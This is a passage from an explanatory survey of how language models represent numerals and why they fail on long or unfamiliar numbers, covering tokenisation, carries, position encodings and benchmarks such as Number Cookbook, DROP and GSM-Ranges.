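which traces a kind of helix. To test it, they gave GPT-J an addition with the wrong first operand and replaced that operand's activation with the helix for the right one. The push towards the right answer was 7.2, against 8.3 with the complete original activation, 6.1 with a general-purpose summary of the same size, and 3.1 with a polynomial. For integer division, multiplying by 1.5 and a simple equation, the helix did worse than the general summary, so it isn't the whole story.

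Razeghi and colleagues also studied GPT-J and found large accuracy gaps between common and less common operands below 100. The helix fits that whole range, and fitting it on only some of the numbers made no meaningful difference. This supports the idea that GPT-J represents the less common operands well enough and that its trouble was with the multiplication itself.

The three accounts overlap considerably. Zhu and colleagues' probes predicted logarithms, so their "linear" code is linear on a logarithmic scale and is consistent with the compressed number line. The digit and wave accounts differ only slightly. In Levy and Geva's scheme, the units digit of 347 sits at 7 × 36° = 252°, exactly the angle of the wave with period 10. The tens digit, 4, sits at 144°, while the wave with period 100 is at 169.2°, which is 4.7 × 36°. The tens digit's angle jumps by 36° each time the digit changes, while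 the wave's angle increases by 3.6° with each integer. It is hard to tell the two schemes apart with a probe that allows small errors.

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, argues that the disagreement comes from the methods. Cacioli measured the distances between the activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. A logarithmic scale matched these distances better than a linear one in every layer tested. It explained 55% to 63% of their variation, while the number of digits explained 8% to 15%. So overall distance mostly reflects size, but a probe for the digits can still find them because they are encoded in other directions in the same vector. Levy and Geva themselves allow that a model may use several redundant codes at once, and the intervention results fit that explanation best.

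Digits and waves matter for unseen numerals because they can be reused. A model that stores each numeral as one memorised item has no stored information about a new one, while a model that stores digits can handle any string of them. Llama 3 8B correctly answers about half of sums of seven two-digit numbers. There are about 10¹⁴ such problems, and Levy and Geva point out that this is far more than any training text could contain.

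### Good internals, bad answers

A precise internal representation doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Yuchi and colleagues asked models which of two numbers was larger, one in scientific notation and one in ordinary notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The numbers had two to nine digits, and each prompt included one solved example. The researchers also trained a linear classifier to read the right answer from the model's activations after the question, then fine-tuned the models on 8,000 such pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent on 1,600 new pairs, where guessing would score 50.

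| Model | Model's own answers | Classifier on its activations | Own answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 |
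| GPT-4.1 mini | 92.1 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.2 | – | – |

Four of the seven small models did barely better than chance when comparing numbers written in different notations, although a simple classifier could find the answer in their activations more than 93% of the time. Difficulty reading the numerals doesn't explain these failures, because the models compared two numbers in the same notation without error, and a probe on Mistral 7B recovered values in both notations with a typical error of 2.3%.

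Part of the failure comes from the prompt. Llama 2 always chose the number in the same position as the answer to the solved example, and swapping the two numbers in the example changed its choice too. All the models improved with more examples, up to about five. But when the two numbers differed by less than about 7%, the small models still guessed at random, and GPT-4.1 was right 75% to 85% of the time. Fine-tuning fixed most of these failures, which suggests that the small models contained the information but had not learned to use it for this kind of question. The training and test questions shared one template, so it's unclear how well the skill carries over to other questions.

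A second explanation is that the information becomes available too late in the network. The best readings of scientific notation came from layers near the top, where few layers remain to use them. Models whose first three layers gave better readings also answered more comparisons correctly. Yuchi and colleagues tested this explanation by adding the classifier's error to the fine-tuning objective, which pushes the model to represent the comparison clearly in its internal layers. Average accuracy rose from 91.6% to 94.8%, with large gains for Mistral and the two Qwen-based models but a drop for Llama 3.1 8B. Improving the representation helped on average, but ordinary fine-tuning on comparison questions produced the larger gain in these models.

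Other tasks show the same gap between what models represent internally and what they output. Štefánik and colleagues found that their probe could read the right answer in at least one layer for 57% of the few subtractions that Llama 3.2 3B got wrong, and for 26% of the multiplications it got wrong. These are probably overestimates, because one correct layer out of many was enough to count. Cacioli found that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B represent durations and distances on orderly logarithmic scales but perform at chance when asked which of two is larger. The scales were clearest in the later layers, but shifting activations along them in those layers barely changed how the models compared numbers.

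These are small models, and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, answers without first working through a problem. Such questions should be much easier for newer models that convert both numbers to one notation before answering.

### How much of the earlier failure was the probe's?

A good part of the apparent imprecision came from the probes used to measure it. The linear probes of Zhu and colleagues came within 1% of the correct value less than half the time, while wave-based probes usually recover the exact integer. Levy and Geva got accuracies of less than 1% and more than 90% from the same activations by changing what the probe looked for. Štefánik and colleagues saw a similar contrast with TunedLens, a general tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words. It recovered earlier pieces of a long numeral no more than two tokens back, and then only half the time. On its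 own, that result would have suggested that the model forgets them.

But the older embeddings were worse. Fu and colleagues trained several kinds of model on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text and tested whether a linear probe could read the last digit of the integers from 0 to 999. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a Transformer with 300 million parameters scored 85. Word2vec, one of the methods that Wallace and colleagues probed in 2019, scored 29, and an LSTM scored about 0. Since the text and the probe were the same, the difference lies in what the models learned.

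In the same experiments, all the models had clear waves with periods 2, 5 and 10, including the LSTM, whose last digits were unreadable. The waves alone therefore don't show that a model's digits can be read. Even a list of how often each number occurs in the text has these waves, because people favour round numbers. A wave of period 10 appears whenever numbers with different last digits differ on average, but reading the digit also requires numbers with the same last digit to lie close together. If numbers ending in 7, such as 347 and 907, are widely scattered, their average can differ from that of numbers ending in 8 even though the two groups overlap too much to tell apart.

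Fu and colleagues then altered the text to find out what makes the digits readable. When they replaced every number with a random one, keeping only the overall frequencies, the score fell from 85 to chance. When they moved runs of numbers into unrelated documents, it fell to 29. When the model could see only one number at a time, the score was 45. So a Transformer learns which numbers share a last digit partly from the surrounding words and partly from nearby numbers, and it learns nothing useful from frequency alone.

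None of these studies repeats the 2019 test that probes failed, which trained them on a low range of numbers and tested them on a higher one. Kadlčík and colleagues held out integers at random, so nearly every test number had neighbours on both sides in the training set. A wave-based probe might extrapolate the fast waves, which repeat every ten numbers, but it would have seen only part of the slow ones. The embeddings may also change at the boundary between the two ranges. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the main direction of variation in GPT-J is close to a straight line up to 99 but jumps at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. A probe trained on two-digit numbers would do poorly above 99, whatever its shape.

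## Can current models handle numerals longer than those they have practised on?

Current models can build any numeral from familiar tokens, even one that never occurred in training, so the main remaining difficulty is length. To calculate with a long numeral, a model has to work out each token's value from its position, match it with the corresponding part of another numeral, and carry from one token to the next. Each extra digit adds to this work and may put tokens at distances from each other that the model has never practised.

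Longer numerals cause one kind of failure by adding work and another by exceeding the lengths a model has practised. A model with a small chance of error at each digit loses accuracy gradually as numerals get longer, even if every length was common in training. If a model has learned a method that works only up to a certain length, its accuracy collapses one digit past that length. The T5 models of Nogueira and colleagues, which trained on 15-digit arithmetic and scored zero on 20 digits, probably had such a method. Commercial models mostly show a gradual decline. Their developers don't publish how many digits their training examples had, so outsiders can't tell exactly which lengths are new to them.

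### How grouping puts place values out of line

Many models read numerals in tokens of up to three digits, usually grouped from the left. In the sum 1234567 + 345678 = 1580245, this splits the first numeral into 123, 456 and 7, and the second into 345 and 678. Grouping from the right, as people do when they write commas, splits the first into 1, 234 and 567 and leaves the second unchanged.

| Numeral | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
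|---|---|---|
| 1234567 | 123 / 456 / 7 | 1 / 234 / 567 |
| 345678 | 345 / 678 | 345 / 678 |
| 1580245 (the sum) | 158 / 024 / 5 | 1 / 580 / 245 |

When digits are grouped in threes from the right, adding 1234567 and 345678 takes three short steps. The last tokens give 567 + 678 = 1,245, so the model writes 245 and carries 1. The next pair gives 234 + 345 + 1 = 580, and the 1 at the front stays as it is. When digits are grouped from the left, tokens in the same position have different place values. The first tokens, 123 and 345, count ten-thousands and thousands, and the second tokens, 456 and 678, count tens and units. To write the first token of the answer, 158, the model must add 123 to the first two digits of 345, then work out a carry from the remaining digits of all the tokens. If it lines up the first tokens instead, it gets 4691347, which is the sum of 1234567 and 3456780.

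Singh and Strouse forced digits to be grouped from the right by adding commas, since a comma always gets its own token. On 90 additions of numerals with seven to nine digits, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 got 75.6% right without commas and 97.8% with them. GPT-4 improved from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as # and $, worked about as well, so the models weren't just benefiting from a familiar format. Separators that kept the digits grouped from the left didn't help, which rules out the extra tokens as the cause.

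Most of GPT-3.5's errors were on additions whose answer has more digits than either operand, such as 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. The tokens of the two operands line up by place value (830 / 208 / 0 and 352 / 945 / 6), but the tokens of the answer (118 / 315 / 36) don't line up with them. GPT-3.5 got 8.25% of these additions right. Its wrong answers almost always had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. This regularity suggests that the model was following a flawed procedure rather than estimating.

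The same problem affected models from 2025, though less severely. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested seven model set-ups on sums of two random numerals of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits, with 100 sums at each length, and asked for only the answer. GPT-5 was clearly more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, so that every token had three digits. Many of its errors were misalignments, in which the answer matches what the model would get if one operand were shifted sideways. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which also appear to use three-digit tokens, most often shifted an operand by three digits, or one token. Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3, which appear to read one digit at a time, most often shifted it by one digit.

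Single-digit tokens avoid uneven groups, but it isn't clear that they are better overall. In *Number Cookbook*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained 900-million-parameter models that were identical except for their tokens. Single-digit tokens gave the best accuracy on addition and multiplication, both at the lengths in training and beyond them, even though the two- and three-digit tokens were grouped from the right. In a 3-billion-parameter model, two-digit tokens did as well as single digits. Bie and colleagues, however, found more misalignment errors overall in the models that read single digits. They compared different companies' models, which differ in many other ways, so the experiment by Yang and colleagues is better evidence about tokens. But its models were small, and three-digit tokens may reduce accuracy much less in a large model.

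Developers split numerals into tokens in different ways. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models use single-digit tokens, while OpenAI's latest open models use tokens of up to three digits.

### Why carries go wrong

Even with perfectly aligned digits, a model must know about a carry before it has written the columns that produce it, because it writes the answer from the left. People adding on paper avoid this difficulty by starting from the right. In the sum above, the ten-thousands digit is 3 + 4 = 7, plus any carry from the columns to its right. The thousands column gives 4 + 5 = 9, which produces a carry only if it receives one. The hundreds column gives 5 + 6 = 11, so it carries into the thousands column, which then carries into the ten-thousands column and makes that digit 8.

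Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that models estimate the carry as a continuous quantity. They call it the carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down to a whole number. For the ten-thousands column,

Φ = 9/10 + 11/100 + 13/1000 + 15/10,000 = 1.0245,

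so the carry is 1, but only just. Wen and colleagues suppose that the model's estimate of Φ includes some random noise. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, the estimate would fall below 1 about 31% of the time, and the model would write 1570245. If Φ were 1.5, the same noise would almost never matter.

Wen and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, with 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers. Errors were common when Φ was close to a whole number and rare in between, as the noise account predicts. Most wrong digits were off by one. Activations in the model's last layer also changed smoothly as Φ increased. The researchers could often correct an answer by reading the column sum and the carry potential from the activations and checking them against each other, so the activations still contained the right information when the model wrote the wrong digit.

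Larger models have the same weakness. About one column in five adds up to 9 or 10, where the carry is easiest to get wrong. Bie and colleagues call this a close carry. Misalignments and close-carry errors together accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Most of Claude's mistakes were carry errors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 misaligned more often.

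Close carries also explain much of the gradual decline. If a model gets each one wrong with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of a correct answer with n close carries is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the chance of error at each close carry, p, is 1%, a model gets 96% of 20-digit sums right, since they have about four close carries, but only 82% of 100-digit sums, which have about 20. Accuracy falls with length even though the model handles the hundredth digit as well as the first. Bie and colleagues tested this on sums with exactly 15 close carries, and the position of the first error often matched the formula well, particularly for Gemma 3. Singh and Strouse had found no link between GPT-3.5's accuracy and the total number of carries. The two findings are compatible if ordinary carries are easy and only close ones cause errors.

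Multiplication is much harder than addition because every digit of one number has to be multiplied by every digit of the other, and the carries are larger. In 99 × 99, the carry out of the tens column is 17, whereas it can never exceed 1 when adding two numbers. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave small open models nearly 17,000 multiplications without letting them write out any working. Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 40% right when both numbers had two digits, 2.6% when both had three, and 0.8% when one had three and the other four. None of these numerals is long or rare, but there are 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers and 8.1 million pairs of a three-digit and a four-digit number, so a model can remember a much smaller share of the larger products and has to calculate instead.

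The noise explanation for addition errors didn't fit these multiplication errors. In Qwen3.5-2B, 92.7% of wrong tens digits had the same parity as the right digit, against 44% expected by chance. Bolton and colleagues link this to the wave of period 2 in number representations, which separates odd numbers from even ones. Models from other families showed no such effect, but they may have been too inaccurate for it to appear.

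### Distances that training did not cover

Carry errors explain a gradual decline better than a sudden collapse. The collapse depends on how the model keeps track of position.

Developers usually give a Transformer a position encoding, a separate signal for the order of its tokens, although it can learn to infer the order without one. Most current models use RoPE, which takes the vectors used to match tokens and rotates them by an angle that grows with each token's position. How well two tokens match then depends on the distance between them. When two eight-digit numerals are added, written in single-digit tokens with a plus sign between them, each pair of digits with the same place value is nine tokens apart. With nine-digit numerals, every such pair is ten tokens apart.

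Yang and colleagues trained models of 100 million parameters on calculations with one to eight digits, using different position encodings. With RoPE, accuracy on integer addition fell from nearly 100% at eight digits to zero at nine. Only about half the digits were right, and the answers were often too short. This suggests that the models had learned, along with the rules of addition, that answers never exceed a certain length. Training didn't correct this false rule because it held for every training example.

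Two alternatives, ALiBi and no position encoding at all, carried over to longer numerals better than RoPE. ALiBi weakens the link between tokens the further apart they are. Ni argues that this should harm arithmetic, since a carry can depend on distant digits. The addition results of Yang and colleagues don't support this, probably because long chains of carries are rare. A column two places away matters only if the next column adds up to exactly 9. RoPE needs fewer examples, which helps explain its popularity. After a million training samples of eight-digit addition, the RoPE model got 97% of digits right, against 78% with no encoding and 23% with ALiBi.

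A model can fail at an unfamiliar distance between tokens even when the text is no longer than usual. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, trained small models to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens, keeping the total length the same. At other delays, models with RoPE did worst and models with no positional encoding did best. Training on a wider range of delays widened the range the models could handle, but less than proportionally. These were artificial copying tasks, so they support the mechanism but don't show how much it affects commercial models, which have read numerals of many lengths and are less likely to have a sharp limit at any one length.

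### The Number Cookbook test

Yang and colleagues also created the most widely used test of basic number skills on numerals of different lengths. It has 17 tasks in four groups: arithmetic, comparison, work on individual digits (such as finding the fifth digit of a numeral) and conversion between notations. It presents numbers as integers, decimals, fractions or scientific notation. Not every task makes sense in every format, so the test covers 41 combinations of task and format. The harder tasks use numerals of up to 20 digits and the easier ones up to 100, with about 1,000 questions for each task and length. An answer counts as an exact match only if every digit is right.

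Yang and colleagues told the models to answer without intermediate steps or tools. GPT-4o added integers almost perfectly up to four digits, but its accuracy fell to about 80% for five to eight digits, 40% for nine to 14 and 15% for 15 to 20. Models also had trouble with tasks that involve no calculation. When asked for the digit at a given position in the longest numerals, GPT-4o was right about 20% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Models picked the larger of two integers more reliably when both had the same length and began with the same digits than when their lengths differed. People would find integers of different lengths easier to compare, since the longer one is larger. The result is consistent with the alignment problem, because the digits of equal-length numerals already line up.

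In the original paper, the terms "in-domain" and "out-of-domain" had an exact meaning only for the small models that Yang and colleagues trained themselves. In-domain numerals had one to eight digits, the lengths in the training examples, and out-of-domain numerals had nine or more. The terms referred only to length, so a numeral of eight digits or fewer was in-domain even if it had not occurred in training.

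Ni ran the test on newer commercial models for a survey in August 2026 and kept the two labels, but did not specify the number of digits at which one ends and the other begins. Nobody outside the companies knows which lengths these models practised on, so "out-of-domain" can only mean "long" here. The table gives the percentage of exact matches.

| Model | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
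| GPT-5.4 | 76.6 | 40.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 3, high reasoning | 86.4 | 85.0 |

Three of the four models lost 29 to 36 points on the longer numerals. GPT-5.4 got 65.2% of individual digits right on these numerals, so its wrong answers must have had about 42% of their digits right on average, which means they weren't random. Comparisons between companies are less reliable, because Ni gives a reasoning setting only for Gemini, and the other two models may have reasoned more or less than either Gemini version.

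The comparison between the two Gemini settings is cleaner because the model is the same. With high reasoning, the gap between shorter and longer numerals shrank from 29.1 points to 1.4. About one answer in seven was still wrong, but the errors no longer had much to do with length. The average question took 6,247 tokens instead of 293, and almost all of them were reasoning. High reasoning also lowered accuracy on the shorter numerals by 6.1 points. Ni's explanation is that extra steps give a model new chances to make mistakes on problems it could already do.

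### What written-out steps supply

A model that answers at once has to work out every carry before it writes the first digit. If it writes out its working, it can start from the right and write down each carry as it goes. The sum of 1234567 and 345678 then becomes 567 + 678, followed by 234 + 345 + 1, and each step uses only short, familiar numerals. Consistent with this, high reasoning raised Gemini's scores on long numerals by 28.7 points on tasks that follow a procedure, such as arithmetic, compared with 9.3 points on tasks such as comparing numbers or converting their format.

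Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to carry out a short program line by line, writing down the value of each variable. It then added six-digit decimals without error, whereas the same model trained to answer directly got 79% right and GPT-4o got 66%. When finding the remainder after dividing six-digit integers, the three models scored 67%, 8% and 1%, respectively. But the step-by-step version took about 17 times as long, and its working for seven-digit decimals exceeded the 2,000-token limit.

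A model can rewrite a question's numbers in better tokens before answering, although, as Ni maintains, reasoning can't change the tokens in which the question arrives. When Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 examples that first repeated the problem with commas in the numbers, it did almost as well as if the question had come with commas. Putting commas only in the answer helped much less, so the model needed the operands in the better grouping too.

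Written steps can also contain errors. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Qwen3-8B multiplies 62 by 79 step by step. It gets both partial products right, 558 and 4,340, but adds them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898. Longer calculations have more steps where such errors can occur.

It is also hard to be sure that a model is answering without written working. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) reports that models often reason in writing even when the prompt asks only for the final answer. One model gave long answers to 76% of the questions in two sets of maths problems, and all 80 of the long answers examined contained a reasoning step. Ni's minimal setting probably has the same flaw. It used no hidden reasoning, but its visible answers averaged 169 tokens, against 38 with high reasoning on the same questions. The extra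 tokens are most likely written working. If so, written steps contributed to the 63.4% for long numerals, and Gemini would score lower without them.

### Calculators and code

A model can also write code to do the arithmetic, since ordinary software easily handles long numerals exactly. Of the seven set-ups Bie and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was the only one whose accuracy didn't fall well below 100% as the numerals grew to 100 digits. It still made some mistakes, either because it didn't run any code or because it copied the result wrongly.

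A model with a calculator has to recognise when a calculation is too hard to do unaided. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tests this with questions that differ only in the size of their numbers. The easiest use numbers from 2 to 40, and the hardest use numbers between a billion and a trillion, such as 39006255142 × 342002902703. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) replaces the small numbers in school-level word problems with large random ones, which makes the arithmetic hard but keeps the reasoning easy. Bolton and colleagues note that commercial models now often use tools for large calculations. Ni recommends code as the default for numerical work in finance, engineering and medicine.

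As of December 2026, a frontier model using code can usually calculate with numerals of any practical length, and a model that reasons at length is nearly as accurate on long numerals as on short ones. Direct answers are much less reliable on long numerals. Ni's scores appear to be the latest for frontier models, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since August, so current accuracy is probably higher at every setting.

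Length still matters when a model uses code, because the model has to copy each operand into the program and the result back out. Adding two 100-digit numbers this way means copying about 300 digits without error. Copying is far easier than adding because it needs no carries and each digit is already in the text, but the model still has to find the right position in a long string.

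## What goes wrong in tasks that depend on reading numbers?

In most tasks that depend on reading numbers, the numbers appear in a match report, a word problem or a table, and the model has to find the right ones and decide what to do with them before it calculates. Larger or less familiar numbers could cause errors at any of these steps. To measure their effect, researchers have changed the numbers in a text while keeping the reasoning required the same.

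### Larger numbers in a reading test

Wallace and colleagues did this with DROP before they ran their probes, and the failure they found led them to test the probes on numbers outside the training range as well. They tested NAQANet, the best public model for DROP in May 2019. It represents each word by its GloVe embedding and a vector computed from its characters. It can answer by copying words from the passage, copying words from the question, picking a count from 0 to 9, or multiplying each number in the passage by +1, −1 or 0 and adding the results.

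NAQANet can add and subtract without knowing how large the numbers are, because it only has to choose a sign for each one. To work out how many years passed between a 1997 match and a 2003 match, it puts +1 on 2003 and −1 on 1997, and the surrounding words are enough for that. Superlative questions, such as who kicked the longest field goal, require a model to know which number is largest. NAQANet scored 67.7 F1 on the 861 superlative questions, compared with 49.2 on all 9,536 questions. F1 gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct one.

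Wallace and colleagues then picked a random integer for each passage and either added it to every number or multiplied every number by it. They changed only the embeddings that NAQANet received for the numbers, not the text, so the right answer stayed at the same place in the passage and the model only had to point to it.

| Change to the numbers | F1, all questions | F1, superlative questions |
|---|---|---|
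| None | 49.2 | 67.7 |
| Add 1 to 20 | 47.7 | 64.1 |
| Add 21 to 100 | 41.4 | 40.4 |
| Multiply by 2 to 10 | 41.1 | 39.3 |
| Multiply by 11 to 100 | 38.8 | 32.0 |
| Write 0 to 20 in words | 45.5 | 63.8 |
| Write 21 to 100 in words | 41.9 | 46.1 |

Small shifts did little harm, but multiplying the numbers by 11 to 100 more than halved the score on superlative questions. NAQANet never had to write a large number or calculate with one, so its failure was in comparing them. This fits the result for GloVe embeddings, where a probe compared numbers at chance level just outside its training range. Scores on the other questions also fell by about 8 points on average, although many of those questions don't depend on the size of the numbers.

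The results for words suggest that the size of the numbers doesn't fully explain the model's failures. Writing numbers like 75 as words ("seventy-five") lowered NAQANet's score by 21.6 points, even though their values stayed the same. DROP passages mostly use words for small numbers, so the model had little practice with the longer word forms. It evidently had trouble with number forms that were rare in its training passages, whatever their value.

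Training on more varied numbers helped. Wallace and colleagues gave NAQANet a second copy of each superlative and comparative training example, with the numbers multiplied by 1 to 10 and then increased by up to 20. They tested it on passages with numbers multiplied by 11 to 20 and then increased by 21 to 40. Its F1 on superlative questions about these larger numbers doubled, and it did slightly better on the original questions. But the training and test ranges overlap. A 30-yard kick becomes 351 to 640 yards in the test, and a 60-yard pass can become up to 620 yards in training. So, as Wallace and colleagues describe it, the extra examples mostly turned extrapolation into interpolation.

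### Multiplying by 100

Two years later, Kim and colleagues tested four DROP models on altered passages for *Have You Seen That Number?*. Unlike Wallace and colleagues, they changed the text itself, so the models had to read the new numerals as well as compare them. One of their examples comes from a census report, which gives a county's population as 49,927 people, 18,009 households and 12,192 families. The question asks for the total of all three:

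49,927 + 18,009 + 12,192 = 80,128

Multiplying each number by 100 multiplies the total by 100 as well:

4,992,700 + 1,800,900 + 1,219,200 = 8,012,800

GenBERT has to write out the new total piece by piece. NumNet+, the strongest of the four models, can still assign +1 to the three numbers and 0 to the rest. It also builds a graph of which numbers in the passage are larger than others, and multiplying all the quantities by 100 doesn't change their order. Both features should have protected NumNet+ from the change. The table gives F1 on all questions.

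| Model | Original numbers | Multiplied by 10 | Multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAQANet | 49.2 | 34.1 | 26.0 |
| NumNet | 68.3 | 43.8 | 31.7 |
| NumNet+ | 84.4 | 66.0 | 58.8 |
| GenBERT | 72.3 | 47.6 | 45.1 |

NumNet+ still lost 25.6 points. The arithmetic didn't get harder, so much of the loss must come from how its text-reading component handles the new numerals, or from flaws in the altered questions.

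NumNet+ also lost 18 points when Kim and colleagues added just 10 to each number, which turns a 45-yard field goal into an ordinary 55-yard one, but some of the altered answers may be wrong. Kim and colleagues justify them by the distributive law, which works for multiplication but not for addition. If two numbers each grow by 10, their sum grows by 20 and their difference stays the same. If the reference answers also grew by 10, many became wrong. Multiplication could produce wrong answers too, because Kim and colleagues left dates and percentages unchanged, so the number of years between two dates should also stay the same.

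### Writing each digit with its place

Part of the problem was how BERT splits numerals into pieces. Kim and colleagues retrained GenBERT on DROP with the numbers written in four other ways, then tested each version on the passages with their numbers multiplied by 100.

| Way of writing numbers | How it writes 2015 | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's usual pieces | – | 42.8 | 45.1 |
| Digits | 2 0 1 5 | 45.0 | 51.8 |
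| Digits with a token for each power | 2 10e3 0 10e2 1 10e1 5 10e0 | 43.0 | 49.9 |
| Digits with place values | 2 1000 0 100 1 10 5 1 | 49.2 | 56.5 |
| E-digit | 2 e 3 0 e 2 1 e 1 5 e 0 | 57.9 | 64.0 |

E-digit, their own proposal, follows each digit with the letter e and the digit's power of ten. The second and third methods also label each digit's place, but they need a separate token for each place. If the training passages contain few numbers in the millions, the token 10e6 gets little training. E-digit uses the same e for every place and an ordinary digit for the power, so a longer number needs no new tokens. When the 45 in the field goal example becomes 4500, "4 e 1 5 e 0" becomes "4 e 3 5 e 2 0 e 1 0 e 0". The power after the first digit shows how large the number is.

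On the original questions, E-digit scored 71.1, slightly below the usual pieces at 72.3, so it helped only when the numbers changed. It also makes the text longer, since a seven-digit number takes 21 tokens. Kim and colleagues tried E-digit only with GenBERT because the other models can't generate numbers in a new spelling.

### Is a 4,500-yard field goal unfamiliar or just impossible?

A model might do badly on a 4,500-yard field goal because the distance makes no sense. Models learn that field goals are usually a few dozen yards long, which helps them distinguish a kick's distance from a date or an attendance figure. Multiplying the distance by 100 removes that clue or makes it misleading. A 20-yard kick becomes a 2,000-yard one, but 2000 in a sports report is usually a year. It is also one of the most common numerals in text, so the model may fail because it has seen 2000 used as a year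 so often.

Some altered passages are also inconsistent. The census report originally gave a density of 48 people per square mile, with 19 per square kilometre in brackets. The altered version changes the first figure to 4,800, which is about 1,850 per square kilometre, but leaves 19 in the brackets. A careful reader would notice the mismatch.

The E-digit experiment suggests that implausible numbers and flawed questions account for at most about a third of GenBERT's loss, and that the way it reads numerals accounts for much of the rest. The E-digit version was tested on the same impossible distances, contradictions and any wrong reference answers as the ordinary version. Compared with its own score on the original questions, it lost 7 points of F1 and 10 points of exact match, while the ordinary version lost 27 and 26. This estimate assumes that the new spelling doesn't itself reduce the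 effect of implausible numbers on the model.

There are also doubts about whether DROP tests numerical reasoning. In *Numerical reasoning in machine reading comprehension tasks*, Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2021) shuffled the words of each question, and six leading models still scored between roughly 35 and 61 F1 on numerical questions. When they paired each comparison question with an unrelated passage, NAQANet still gave 98% of the answers it had previously got right, GenBERT 57% and NumNet+ 22%.

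A model can answer some of these questions without reading the numbers. If a question asks whether a county has more people or more households, "people" is always a safe guess. This weakens Wallace and colleagues' conclusion that NAQANet's F1 of 89.0 on either-or comparisons is a sign of skill with numbers. Superlative questions are harder to guess, so the sharp fall in their scores is better evidence. Guessing also hides some of the damage in the altered tests, because a model that never used the numbers can't lose points when they change.

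### Word problems with numbers in the millions

Newer models write out their reasoning, which lets researchers separate two kinds of mistake. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built a test called GSM-Ranges from GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems. In one problem, Judy teaches 5 dance classes every weekday and 8 on Saturday, each class has 15 students, and each student pays $15. Her weekly income is

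(5 × 5 + 8) × 15 × 15 = $7,425.

In the hardest version, she teaches 3,124,213 classes every weekday and 7,832,129 on Saturday, with 25 students paying $35 each. The steps are the same:

(5 × 3,124,213 + 7,832,129) × 25 × 35 = $20,521,544,750.

Shrestha and colleagues made six such levels from 100 problems, with 5,000 problems in each level. At level 1, each number keeps its original number of digits. At level 2, the numbers lie between 100 and 1,000, and the range rises tenfold with each later level, reaching 1 million to 10 million at level 6. To keep the answers manageable, they enlarged only one side of any multiplication.

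When a model answered incorrectly, GPT-4o translated the model's written reasoning into a computer program without correcting its logic. If the program gave the right answer, the model had reasoned correctly but had miscalculated or miscopied a number. If the program also gave a wrong answer, the error was in the logic. Manual checks agreed with this grading in 197 of 200 cases. The table gives each kind of error as a percentage of all answers.

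| Model | Logical errors, level 1 | Logical errors, level 6 | Calculation and copying errors, level 1 | Calculation and copying errors, level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.3 | 38.5 | 3.6 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.5 | 19.4 | 1.9 | 68.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 16.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.5 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4o | 5.1 | 5.3 | 0.1 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

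Most of the extra errors are calculation errors, as one would expect given the difficulty of long numerals. But the smaller models also chose wrong steps more often when the numbers were larger. Misgrading can't explain much of this, because at the error rate found in the manual check, less than one point of GPT-3.5 Turbo's calculation errors would be mislabeled as logical errors.

Shrestha and colleagues suspect that the models were trained mostly on problems with small numbers. In GSM8K, 94.9% of the numbers are below 1,000. For most models, logical errors rose faster between levels 1 and 3 than between levels 3 and 6, which would make sense if all numbers beyond some size are about equally unfamiliar. But the test can't separate the effect of a number being outside the training range from the effects of its length and rarity, since a random seven-digit number is longer than most and probably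 rare in any text.

Large numbers made the smaller models less likely to reason correctly, but rarely kept them from finding the right steps over repeated attempts. When Shrestha and colleagues sampled one answer per problem, Gemma 2 2B reasoned correctly on 74 of 100 problems at level 1 and 59 at level 6. When they sampled 48 answers per problem, at least one answer had correct logic for 92 problems at level 1 and 94 at level 6.

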